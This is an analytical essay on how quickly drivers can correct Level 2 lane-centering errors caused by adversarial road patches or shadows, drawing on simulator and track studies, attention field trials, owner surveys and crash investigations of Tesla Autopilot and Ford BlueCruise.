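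However, the participants knew that failures were coming and had met dozens of them, on an empty road. Research on planned takeovers suggests that unprepared drivers are about one second slower. When Mole and colleagues added one second, more than 75% of failures ended with the car leaving its lane in two examples:

- Rural road: a car at 60 mph goes straight on at a bend of 500 metres radius and leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds.
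- Motorway: a car at 70 mph goes straight on at a bend of 2,000 metres radius and leaves its lane in 2.7 seconds.

On the rural road, the formula gives the average driver 0.9 seconds remaining at takeover, so a one-second delay uses up all of it.

The high failure rate therefore depends on a delay that Mole and colleagues took from takeovers with a request. We don't know whether surprise delays drivers by a full second when the failure is silent and they are watching.

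In another respect, their test is lenient, because it treats the car as a single point that leaves the lane only when it crosses the line. On the rural bend, which has the same curvature as the false curve in the earlier calculation, a RAV4's mirrors would touch the line after about 1.0 second, not 1.6. A driver who takes over after 1.1 seconds just passes the simulation's test, although the side of the car is already over the line.

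The formula should not be applied to the fastest patch attacks, because the most severe failure in the experiment took 2.23 seconds. If F is 0.9 seconds, the formula predicts an average response time of 0.25 seconds, which is shorter than the 0.45 seconds Paula and colleagues give for a driver's mean information processing time alone. If F is below about 0.5 seconds, it predicts that drivers respond before the failure begins. Converting the 0.9 seconds to the experiment's measure, which ignores the car's width, raises it to about 1.4 seconds, still below 2.23. Even the rural-road simulation applies the model below the range the researchers tested.

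### One failure that nobody expected

Paula and colleagues tested surprised drivers in a moving simulator built from a Volkswagen Golf. The 32 participants first travelled 8.7 kilometres with a Level 2 system that made no mistakes. They then reached a bend with a 190-metre radius, too tight for the system's limit on sideways acceleration, and the car ran wide into the oncoming lane. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the centre line. The researchers based this behaviour on road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla.

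One of the 32 participants distrusted the system and was already steering by hand. The other 31 all crossed the line, although the researchers judged them highly attentive. These drivers reported feeling the need to intervene when the car was close to the line or crossing it. The 16 participants who had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet describing its limits did no better than the rest.

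Once the car crossed the line, the drivers took 0.37 seconds on average to begin moving their hands and another 0.44 seconds to start steering. They needed the extra 0.44 seconds mainly because 29 of the 31 had their hands off the wheel. Paula and colleagues add the time to reach the full steering angle and recommend a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. That range combines the uncertainty in three averages, so it doesn't describe the fastest and slowest drivers. The reaction time is also measured from the line crossing, some time after the steering error began.

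This is the strongest evidence against a quick response from a watching driver. Mole's participants were waiting for the car to drift, but Paula's had no reason to expect it and seem to have taken reaching the line as their signal to steer. A driver who waits that long cannot keep the car in its lane. However, the result comes from a single bend, where a car running wide can look normal until quite late. A sudden swerve on a straight road should be easier to spot.

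### Tests in real cars

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, BMW engineers Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested how drivers responded to steering errors on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people drove at about 65 to 70 mph with their hands off the wheel. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat, who had pedals and could grab the wheel, triggered two drifts towards the right-hand shoulder. The first came with an urgent takeover request, and the second about twenty minutes later with no warning.

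Across both drifts, the 18 drivers with available results reacted between 0.417 and 1.435 seconds after the sideways movement began, and they were significantly slower without the warning. Several drivers crossed the line with one wheel, but none crashed or lost control. Drivers who believed the system was responsible for the driving grabbed the wheel just as quickly as the others.

These times are encouraging because they come from real traffic and include the time to reach for the wheel, but the conditions were favourable. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear. By the time of the silent drift, every participant had experienced one steering error that day. The paper doesn't state how sharp the drifts were, so we can't compare them directly with a patch attack.

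Witt and colleagues say that every driver could control both drifts. But they report that some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver had to help stabilise the car. They do not say how often this happened, and in their discussion section they say no such help was needed. A private driver has no safety driver in the passenger seat, so each of these cases should arguably count as a failure.

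In a follow-up study, drivers reacted significantly faster when the car was close to another object. This fits the general finding that drivers react faster in more urgent situations. Although a barrier beside the lane leaves less room to correct an error, the result suggests that it may partly make up for this by prompting drivers who see it to react sooner.

Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, measured how strong a steering error drivers can correct. On a closed track, 61 people drove a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype lane-centering system at up to 110 km/h while the researchers injected unexpected steering torque. Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel could recover when the torque rose at 5 newton-metres per second to as much as 1.7 newton-metres.

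A steering error of 1.7 newton-metres reaches full strength in about a third of a second. At the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, it pulls about as hard as a 900-gram weight, which a resting hand would feel at once and could easily resist. Garbacik and colleagues found that having hands on or off the wheel significantly affected whether drivers recovered. The 1.7 newton-metre figure is specific to the car they tested, since the same torque can turn one car's wheels further than another's.

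### Which response time to use

The evidence suggests that an attentive driver takes about 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average to correct a sharp steering error, measured from the start of the error. The lower figure comes from drivers who expected a failure and had their hands on the wheel, so it is close to a best case. For a slow driver, 2.5 seconds is a reasonable estimate. No single number fits gradual errors, because drivers take longer when the car drifts more slowly.

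The most severe failure in Mole's study produced a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², the same as in the earlier example at 72 km/h, where the driver had 1.2 seconds to respond and stay in the lane. An average response of 1.1 seconds would be just fast enough. But at the study's speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h), the error turned the car by 5.7 degrees per second. At 72 km/h, the same sideways acceleration turns it by only 2.3 degrees per second, so the driver sees the view ahead swing less and may notice the error later.

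For a surprised driver who waits for the line, a better estimate of the time before steering starts is the time the car takes to reach the line plus the 0.8 seconds that Paula's drivers needed to start steering. In the same example, this gives 2.2 seconds, which is only just soon enough to stay within 2.5 metres. At 108 km/h, it gives 1.7 seconds, but the driver has only 1.3 seconds.

### Controllability grades

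Carmakers have a formal way to express how reliably drivers cope with a fault. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, defines four grades of controllability:

- C0: controllable in general.
- C1: at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm.
- C2: at least 90% can, but fewer than 99%.
- C3: fewer than 90% can.

Engineers combine the grade with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to determine how rigorously they must develop the system. A road patch doesn't break any component, so it falls outside the faults the standard was written for. The grades are still useful for judging the claim that drivers can override.

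By this measure, Mole's simulated drivers earn a C2 for a 2-second failure, since 98.7% of takeovers were safe. With the extra second for surprise, both road examples fall to C3. On Paula's bend, all 31 drivers crossed the line, so they all failed if that counts as harm. They did much better if harm means hitting the oncoming car, because they were back in their lane after 1.91 seconds on average and the car was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed.

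Small experiments cannot establish the better grades. Even if all 18 of Witt's drivers count as successes, we can be 95% confident only that at least about 85% of similar drivers would succeed, which is not enough for C2. At the same confidence level, a claim of 90% would need at least 29 drivers, all of them successful, and a claim of 99% would need at least 299. The drivers would also have to resemble the public, including people who are tired or looking elsewhere.

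### Would drivers act before the swerve?

A driver who distrusted a patch on sight could take over before it had any effect and would not need to react quickly. Sato and colleagues used an online survey to test whether drivers would do this. Of the 100 drivers surveyed, 79 had used lane centering. The researchers asked participants to imagine that the system was steering, showed them images of a local road during the approach to a patch, and asked at each image whether they would take over. They told participants that the survey was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

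Even with the most visible pattern, under 25% of participants chose to take over in the last image, just before the patch would have started to affect the steering. Under 20% did so 2.5 seconds or more before the car would have left its lane. For the two fainter patterns, the rate at that point was below 15%, about the same as for a patch with no pattern.

Respondents chose answers beside a still image instead of driving, so the survey could have overstated or understated how often drivers would take over. It drew attention to the road surface, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be in a car. But Sato and colleagues also excluded anyone who chose to take over on the unpatched road, which removed some of the most cautious drivers. The researchers expect lower takeover rates on highways, where the patch is further away and harder to see.

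Shadows seem no easier to recognise. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), people watched simulated driving videos in which strips of sunlight imitated lane lines. They raised an alert about as often as they did in normal scenes.

For most drivers, response time would therefore begin only when the car starts to swerve. It is hard to call them careless, because repaired roads and patches of sunlight are common, and a driver who took over at every one would get little use out of lane centering.

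## How much attention drivers pay when the car steers

Most of the response times above come from drivers who were watching the road, often because the researchers made sure they were. Ordinary drivers don't always watch the road. In a four-week field trial of lane centering, while the system was on, drivers spent 6% to 34% of their time handling phones, food or controls, depending on who they were and how long they had had the car.

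### Why it is hard to watch reliable automation

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. According to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, NASA researchers who studied highly automated cockpits found that the better the automation performed, the harder it was for pilots to monitor. Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long, repetitive watch the vigilance decrement.

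*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that some supervising drivers pick up a phone or use the entertainment system, while others let their minds wander unintentionally because the task is monotonous. Both groups need time to work out what the road and the car are doing before they can respond well. Studies that film drivers tend to miss mind-wandering, because the driver may still be looking straight ahead.

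Drivers trust a system more with each uneventful trip, and close supervision comes to seem less necessary. A system that has handled the same commute two hundred times will probably handle it again tomorrow, so drivers may be least watchful on the roads they know best. Relying on that record is sensible for ordinary errors, but it fails for a perception attack, because the system's record on a road has no bearing on whether someone laid a patch there overnight.

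### Four weeks with a Volvo

The best-known field evidence comes from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AgeLab. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), whose figures were corrected for errors in how analysts had coded the video, reported that a month with Pilot Assist more than tripled the likelihood of disengagement and made drivers 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

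These multiples sound more alarming than the percentages behind them. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) combined the first ten drivers (group A) with two later groups, making 29 drivers in all. In weeks 3 and 4, group A had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time in manual driving. The 17-fold figure appears to come from this comparison with manual driving, not from one with the start of the trial. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 88.

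The interval is wide because there was little driving to analyse. The study counted only driving on motorway-type roads at over 25 mph, and in those two weeks the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for about one hour under those conditions. Hands-off episodes averaged 11 seconds, so the total hands-off time represents roughly 20 episodes.

The researchers also recorded "visual-manual" activity, which includes using a phone or the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming and reaching for things. The table gives each figure for weeks 1–2 and then for weeks 3–4.

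| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Visual-manual activity, Pilot Assist | Visual-manual activity, manual driving | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

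In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer of these things with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, perhaps because they were wary of an unfamiliar system. By the last two weeks, they did more of them with Pilot Assist. Group C was busy with something other than driving about a third of the time from the start. It supplied over four fifths of the hours with Pilot Assist, so its figures are the most precise, but they describe only nine people.

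It is hard to know why group C was different. Volvo had updated the software before group C's trial began, and a researcher who drove the cars noticed that the steering stayed active in places where it used to switch off. Group C's training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the training for groups A and B had emphasised its limits. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either other group. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the paper, suggests that these drivers may have become distracted sooner because they had spent so long on roads where the system works well. If so, improving the system would make the driver a weaker safeguard.

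Holding the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is watching the road. Drivers in Group B almost never took their hands off the wheel, but in the last two weeks they spent a quarter of their Pilot Assist time on visual-manual activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks.

Drivers may still be looking at the road during visual-manual activity, such as holding a phone. Group C's drivers held a phone for 9.0% of their driving time but manipulated one for only 0.5%. The percentages for visual-manual activity are better read as an upper limit on this kind of distraction than as a measure of where drivers looked.

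### Where drivers look

The closest evidence on glances comes from *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off themselves during ordinary, non-emergency highway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer driving-related glances, such as mirror checks, with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. Their most frequent and longest glances away with Autopilot on were down or to the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than 2 seconds.

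Drivers did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer between glances away. They may also have been more attentive than usual at these moments, since a driver about to take over has some reason to look up. The study cannot show how drivers behave midway through a long stretch of automated driving.

The dashboard can also draw a driver's eyes away from the road at a bad time. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when hands-free driving automation switched itself off, drivers made shorter glances at the road and looked back and forth between the road and the instrument display, probably to find out what had happened. A driver who feels an odd movement after a silent failure might also look down at the display.

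### What owners report

The Volvo trial involved new users in borrowed cars. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 phone and online survey of 604 US owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, while the other two required hands on the wheel.

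The table gives the share of owners who said they did each thing at least sometimes, first with the system on and then with it off.

| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54%, 12% | 22%, 10% | 44%, 19% |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44%, 5% | 15%, 8% | 40%, 14% |
| Texting | 49%, 14% | 19%, 10% | 44%, 18% |

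Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both formally require hands on the wheel, so the gap between them suggests that something besides this rule affects drivers' comfort. But Tesla owners were younger and more often male than Nissan owners, and Mueller and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of the system from that of its owners.

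These self-reports are imprecise. People may hide habits they know to be dangerous, and a few seem to answer carelessly, since 6% of Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off. I would ignore the smallest percentages in the survey. I would trust the large differences between driving with the system on and off more, because the same people answered both questions.

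The survey answers about specific events are the most useful for judging takeover. Mueller and colleagues asked drivers whether their car had ever done something unexpected that forced them to step in suddenly. It had for 48% of Autopilot users and about a quarter of the other two groups. They then asked what the driver had been doing the last time this happened.

- No hand on the wheel: 47% of Super Cruise users, 24% of Autopilot users and 23% of ProPILOT Assist users.
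- Doing something that involved looking away from the road: 10%, 16% and 9% respectively.

These answers describe what drivers were doing when the system went wrong, which is what matters in an attack. The samples are small, roughly 50 to 100 people per system, and the drivers may have misremembered. The samples also exclude anyone who never noticed the error.

### The evidence for vigilant drivers

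The strongest evidence that drivers do stay attentive comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman's team at MIT. The team recorded Tesla drivers on ordinary trips, with Autopilot on for 34.8% of the miles, and reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. Reviewers identified 8,729 of these as "tricky situations" and checked whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. In every case, they judged the driver "functionally vigilant", meaning attentive enough to do the job.

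This is consistent with the glance studies. Most looks at a phone coincide with nothing dangerous, and drivers can choose quiet moments for them. Drivers who look down on an empty straight road and look up before a junction may be distracted quite often and still deal with almost every difficulty. This supports the override claim for ordinary errors.

However, an attacker can put a patch on the empty straight. *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down the tricky situations, with a slightly different total of 8,682. The driver anticipated the problem and prevented it from developing in 90.6% of them, and responded rapidly to something that had already begun in only 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". A perception attack gives the driver little to anticipate, so the relevant cases are the 4.5%, or about 390. If they were a fair sample of sudden problems,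 the absence of slow responses among them would put the true rate of slow responses below about 1%.

But the team selected cases in a way that makes a low rate likely. It started with disengagements, and a driver who doesn't notice an error may never disengage Autopilot. If the car drifts and corrects itself while the driver is reading a message, nothing marks the event for review. A crash would have been hard to miss, but the data contained none. The reviewers also judged timeliness by eye, without a fixed limit in seconds.

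The sample also favoured a finding of high vigilance. According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the team recruited Tesla owners through forums, social networks and word of mouth, while drivers who borrowed MIT's own cars had their driving records checked and received more training than a normal buyer. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, is a long-standing critic of Tesla and discloses a personal dispute with Fridman, but the recruitment details do not depend on his opinion of either.

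He also reports a limit that Fridman's team acknowledged, which I find more important than the recruitment. Autopilot made enough mistakes at the time to keep drivers familiar with its weaknesses, and this may have helped them stay alert. The result may not hold for a later system that makes fewer mistakes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the problem is complacency rather than ignorance.

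### Looking without expecting to act

A driver who sees a problem in time may still wait for the car to deal with it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reanalysed data from the 76 drivers in two of those experiments and described the set-up in detail (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

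Each driver supervised a Volvo XC90 from behind the wheel for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. A safety driver hidden in the back seat controlled the XC90, which let the researchers make the simulated automation almost perfect. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The XC90 did not brake or warn the driver.

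About a third of the drivers hit the object, some without even putting their hands on the wheel, although they had a reasonable chance to avoid it. They could first see it about 11 seconds before reaching it, when the road went over a crest. The car in front then hid it for a while, and when that car changed lanes, the drivers had about 3 seconds left.

The researchers had told all 76 participants to supervise continuously and intervene when needed, and had given objects in the lane as an example of something the system might not handle. Sixty of them had received this as detailed classroom training, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the crashes. Even so, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and all of them had reported high trust that it would handle the situation.

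Thirty of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go for more than 5 seconds. They crashed about as often as the others and responded no sooner. Holding the wheel shortens the movement needed to steer, but the driver must still decide to steer first.

Watching the road still matters. In a further analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Drivers who reacted slowly to attention reminders or stared unusually fixedly at the middle of the road were also more likely to crash. Low attention and high trust seem to occur in many of the same drivers, so cameras could identify some of them. But the fixed stare suggests that drivers can face forwards with their eyes open without supervising the car.

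*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports similar evidence from a simulator. When a hazard developed, drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than drivers in manual control, and came closer to a collision. Automation made no consistent difference to how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian approaching from the left, so the delay seems to have arisen largely between seeing the hazard and responding to it.

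An attack that makes the car swerve on a straight road should be easier for the driver to notice than the failure in the Gothenburg test, where the car carried on normally and the driver had to realise that it was about to fail. Such a visible error may explain why, in the BMW engineers' highway test, drivers who thought the system was responsible for the driving grabbed the wheel just as quickly as the others. Trust probably matters more when the false path looks plausible, as it may in a gentle drift.

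### Estimates for driving with the system on

None of these studies directly measured the share of driving time that drivers spend looking away for longer than a time budget. The Volvo and Autopilot figures allow a rough estimate, given two assumptions.

The Volvo drivers spent 5.7% to 33.7% of their Pilot Assist time on visual-manual activity. People usually look back and forth during such activity, so if the drivers looked away from the road for half of it, their eyes were off the road for about 3% to 17% of their Pilot Assist time. This roughly matches the 9% to 16% of owners who said they were doing something that involved looking away when their car last surprised them, although this could be a coincidence.

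If all these looks away follow the Autopilot pattern, 22% of them last more than 2 seconds. If those long looks average 3 seconds and the others average 1 second, then in every 100 looks the 22 long ones take 66 seconds in total and the 78 short ones take 78. Long looks would therefore make up 46% of the time spent looking away, or about 1% to 8% of driving time.

| Driver's state with the system on | Estimate | Evidence |
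|---|---|---|
| Eyes away from the road | 3–17% of the time | Half of the visual-manual activity in Reagan and colleagues |
| In a look away of more than 2 seconds | 1–8% of the time | The row above, with glance lengths from Morando and colleagues |
| No hand on the wheel, hands-on system | 0–6% of the time | Reagan and colleagues |
| No hand on the wheel, hands-on system | 23–24% of sudden interventions | Mueller and colleagues |
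| No hand on the wheel, hands-free system | 47% of sudden interventions | Mueller and colleagues |

The time budget determines which of the first two rows applies. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, the driver has 1.2 seconds to respond and stay in the lane, and even an attentive driver needs about 1.1. Almost any look away would use up the difference, so the 3–17% range applies, unless the driver feels the car turn before seeing it. If the car can safely stray 2.5 metres, the budget is 2.2 seconds and a brief glance may end in time. The 1–8% range is then closer, although it includes some long looks that are nearly over when the attack begins and leaves out shorter ones that end too late for the driver to respond.

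Camera recordings and owners' recollections differ by a factor of four or more on how often drivers have their hands on the wheel. The Volvo cameras recorded drivers' actual behavior, but in only one car, which reminded them to hold the wheel, and the drivers knew they were being filmed. The owners were unobserved in their own cars, but had to remember a single moment. For hands-on systems, I would assume that drivers have no hand on the wheel for 5% to 25% of the time. For hands-free systems, half the time is a reasonable starting point, though a driver could properly keep both hands off the wheel for a whole journey on roads where the system permits it.

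## What crash investigations show

Unlike experiments, crash investigations cover people who were using the system on an ordinary trip, with no researchers watching and nobody else ready to grab the wheel. The most useful case for lane centering is a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, because it began with the kind of steering error that an attacker would try to cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs.

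### Six seconds in Mountain View

A 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on and the cruise speed set to 75 mph. His lane ran alongside a left-hand exit lane. Where the two lanes separate, white lines enclose a widening triangle of pavement called a gore, which ends at a concrete barrier. Autosteer turned the car into the gore, and the car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier.

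| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to cushion | Steering wheel angle | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 64.2 mph | 199 m | 1.6° left | Car follows another vehicle in its lane |
| 5.9 s | 64.1 mph | 171 m | 5.6° left | Autosteer turns towards the gore |
| 4.9 s | 63.1 mph | 142 m | 0.8° left | Wheel is almost straight again |
| 3.9 s | 61.9 mph | 114 m | 0.3° right | Car is in the middle of the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate |
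| 2.9 s | 62.4 mph | 86 m | 1.1° right | Car keeps accelerating |
| 1.9 s | 65.3 mph | 58 m | 1.0° right | Car keeps accelerating |
| 0.9 s | 68.4 mph | 28 m | 3.8° left | Car keeps accelerating |
| 0 s | 70.8 mph | 0 m | not recorded | Impact |

The driver never braked or steered away, and he died of his injuries. Autopilot failed silently, giving no alert as the car entered the gore. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking didn't react either, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions.

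The car detected no force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel from about six seconds before the crash until impact. Over the whole trip, it detected none for 34.4% of the time that Autopilot was on. His hands may have been on the wheel for some of that time, since a resting hand may not register. During the last 19 minutes, Autopilot gave two visual hands-off warnings, one of which escalated to a sound. On that type of road, Autopilot gave its first warning only after three minutes without detected force, so the last six seconds were too short to trigger one.

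A strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone when he crashed. In the 11.5 minutes before the crash, the phone transferred an average of 204 kilobytes per minute, about what online play uses. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone, but they concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

In its probable cause finding, the NTSB said that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of limitations in its vision software, and that the driver failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on the automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to his inattention.

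Investigators never established exactly why Autosteer turned. The line on the right of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers surmised that the system had briefly lost track of its lane, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. When investigators drove through four days later in similar light, they could see the lines clearly. A perception attack tries to create the same mismatch, in which the camera misreads a lane that a driver can see clearly.

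The crash would probably not have been fatal if the crash cushion had been working. A human driver in a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier, and vehicles had hit it at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did. Drivers without automation also make fatal errors at this junction, so such errors are not unique to Autopilot.

### He had corrected the same error before

The driver had told his family and a friend that Autopilot had steered towards this gore. The NTSB checked 15 days of logs from his morning commutes and found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back to the right within 2 seconds. On 19 March he wrote to the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

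Four days later he didn't respond. He knew about the error and where it happened, and had recently corrected it, so a lack of warning or skill can't explain the crash. His behavior seems to be an extreme example of the variation within one person that Mole and colleagues measured. His phone had also logged the game as active during the commute on 19 March, so a habit of playing on the way to work had not stopped him from catching the earlier swerve.

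This evidence both supports and undercuts Tesla's claim that a driver can override Autopilot. An ordinary driver with his hands on the wheel did so twice, but he failed to the third time, although he had far longer than 2 seconds.

### How the time compares with an attack

The wrong turn was about as sharp as one caused by a patch attack. The car's sideways acceleration reached 0.122 g, or 1.2 m/s², which at 64 mph corresponds to a curvature of about 0.0015 per metre. The implied curvature in the early patch tests on openpilot was 0.0015 to 0.0022 per metre. If Autosteer had held that turn, a centred car would have touched the lane line after 1.1 seconds, and the driver would have had to respond within about 0.9 seconds to stay in the lane. The log has only one reading per second, and the wheel was straightening by the next reading, so the real times were probably a little longer.

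The driver had so much more time because the cushion was still 171 metres away. Hard braking at 7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, would have stopped the car if he had started about 2 seconds before impact. He therefore had nearly 4 seconds to start braking, and steering could have avoided the crash even later if the next lane was clear.

| Event | Time from the steering error to the obstacle |
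|---|---|
| Mountain View | 5.9 s |
| Simulated patch at 65 mph, barrier beside the lane | 0.97 s |
| Simulated shadow at 60 mph, road edge on a bend | 0.42 s |

An attentive driver who takes 1.1 to 1.3 seconds to respond would have had ample time in Mountain View but none to spare in the two simulated attacks. Even a driver who takes 2.5 seconds would have survived in Mountain View, so the crash shows that a driver can fail even with plenty of time to respond. The driver's two earlier corrections don't show that he would have responded in time to a fast attack, since a response that takes up to 2 seconds may come too late when the barrier is right beside the lane.

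### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The largest official review of Autopilot crashes is EA22002, an investigation that NHTSA ran from June 2022 to April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

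- Frontal collisions with a vehicle, object or person in the Tesla's path: 211.
- Road departures in low traction, for example on wet roads: 145.
- Road departures after the driver inadvertently switched Autosteer off: 111.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives estimates of how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal collisions, those for which the agency could make an estimate. The hazard was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and for less than 2 seconds in only 8.

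The agency could also determine how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver didn't steer or steered equally late. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had satisfied Tesla's engagement checks at the time.

In its closing summary, NHTSA found that Autopilot's safeguards against misuse were too weak for the amount of control it had over the car. NHTSA blamed this mismatch for foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes, including at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a role. Tesla had already recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. Other manufacturers' systems paused while the driver corrected the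 steering and then resumed, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved.

The percentages for late responses overstate how often drivers in general respond late, because a driver who brakes in time usually avoids the crash and never enters the sample. Late responses would be common among crashes even if drivers were generally attentive. The visibility times are stronger evidence of inattention. In more than half of the measured cases, the driver missed a hazard that had been in view for 5 seconds or more.

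### Frontal collisions and lane departures

Frontal collisions resemble the Gothenburg test more than an attack on the steering, because in both the car gives no sign that anything is wrong. The 5 or 10 seconds for which a hazard was visible therefore cannot be compared with a time budget that starts when the steering goes wrong.

Neither group of road departures closely resembles a perception attack. In the low-traction crashes, the tyres lost grip and the car usually left its lane almost at once, so the driver had little time to react and steering had limited effect. In the other group, the driver turned the wheel far enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control stayed on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the override.

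Those 111 crashes show a weakness in the override. Turning the wheel does cancel Autosteer, as Tesla says, but some drivers cancelled it without noticing and then let the car drift off the road. A driver who nudges the car back after an attack and then relaxes could also fail to notice that Autosteer is off.

NHTSA had no separate category for crashes in which Autosteer followed the wrong path on a dry road. A crash like the one in Mountain View could count as a frontal collision, because the car hit an obstacle head-on. We therefore can't tell from the totals how many of the 467 crashes began with misdirected steering. NTSB discusses four Autopilot crashes in its Mountain View report, and only the Mountain View crash began this way. In the other three, two Teslas hit trailers crossing the road and one hit a parked fire engine.

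### Investigations from 2026

The most recent major findings concern Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

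In San Antonio, the driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The Board found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Ford responded that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

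Ford's answer is consistent with the Board's findings. In both crashes, lane centering was working and kept the car in a lane blocked by a stopped vehicle. The crashes provide little evidence of how drivers respond to a swerve, but they show that a hands-free system can be in use when its driver is in no state to supervise it. In both cities, the driver immediately ahead had steered around the stopped vehicle. In Philadelphia, that driver responded in time but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

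Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires the driver's constant attention. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA has upgraded an investigation of the system that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The agency opened the case after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control. If the agency confirms that pattern, it will be further evidence that a camera-based system can lose its view of the road without warning the driver.

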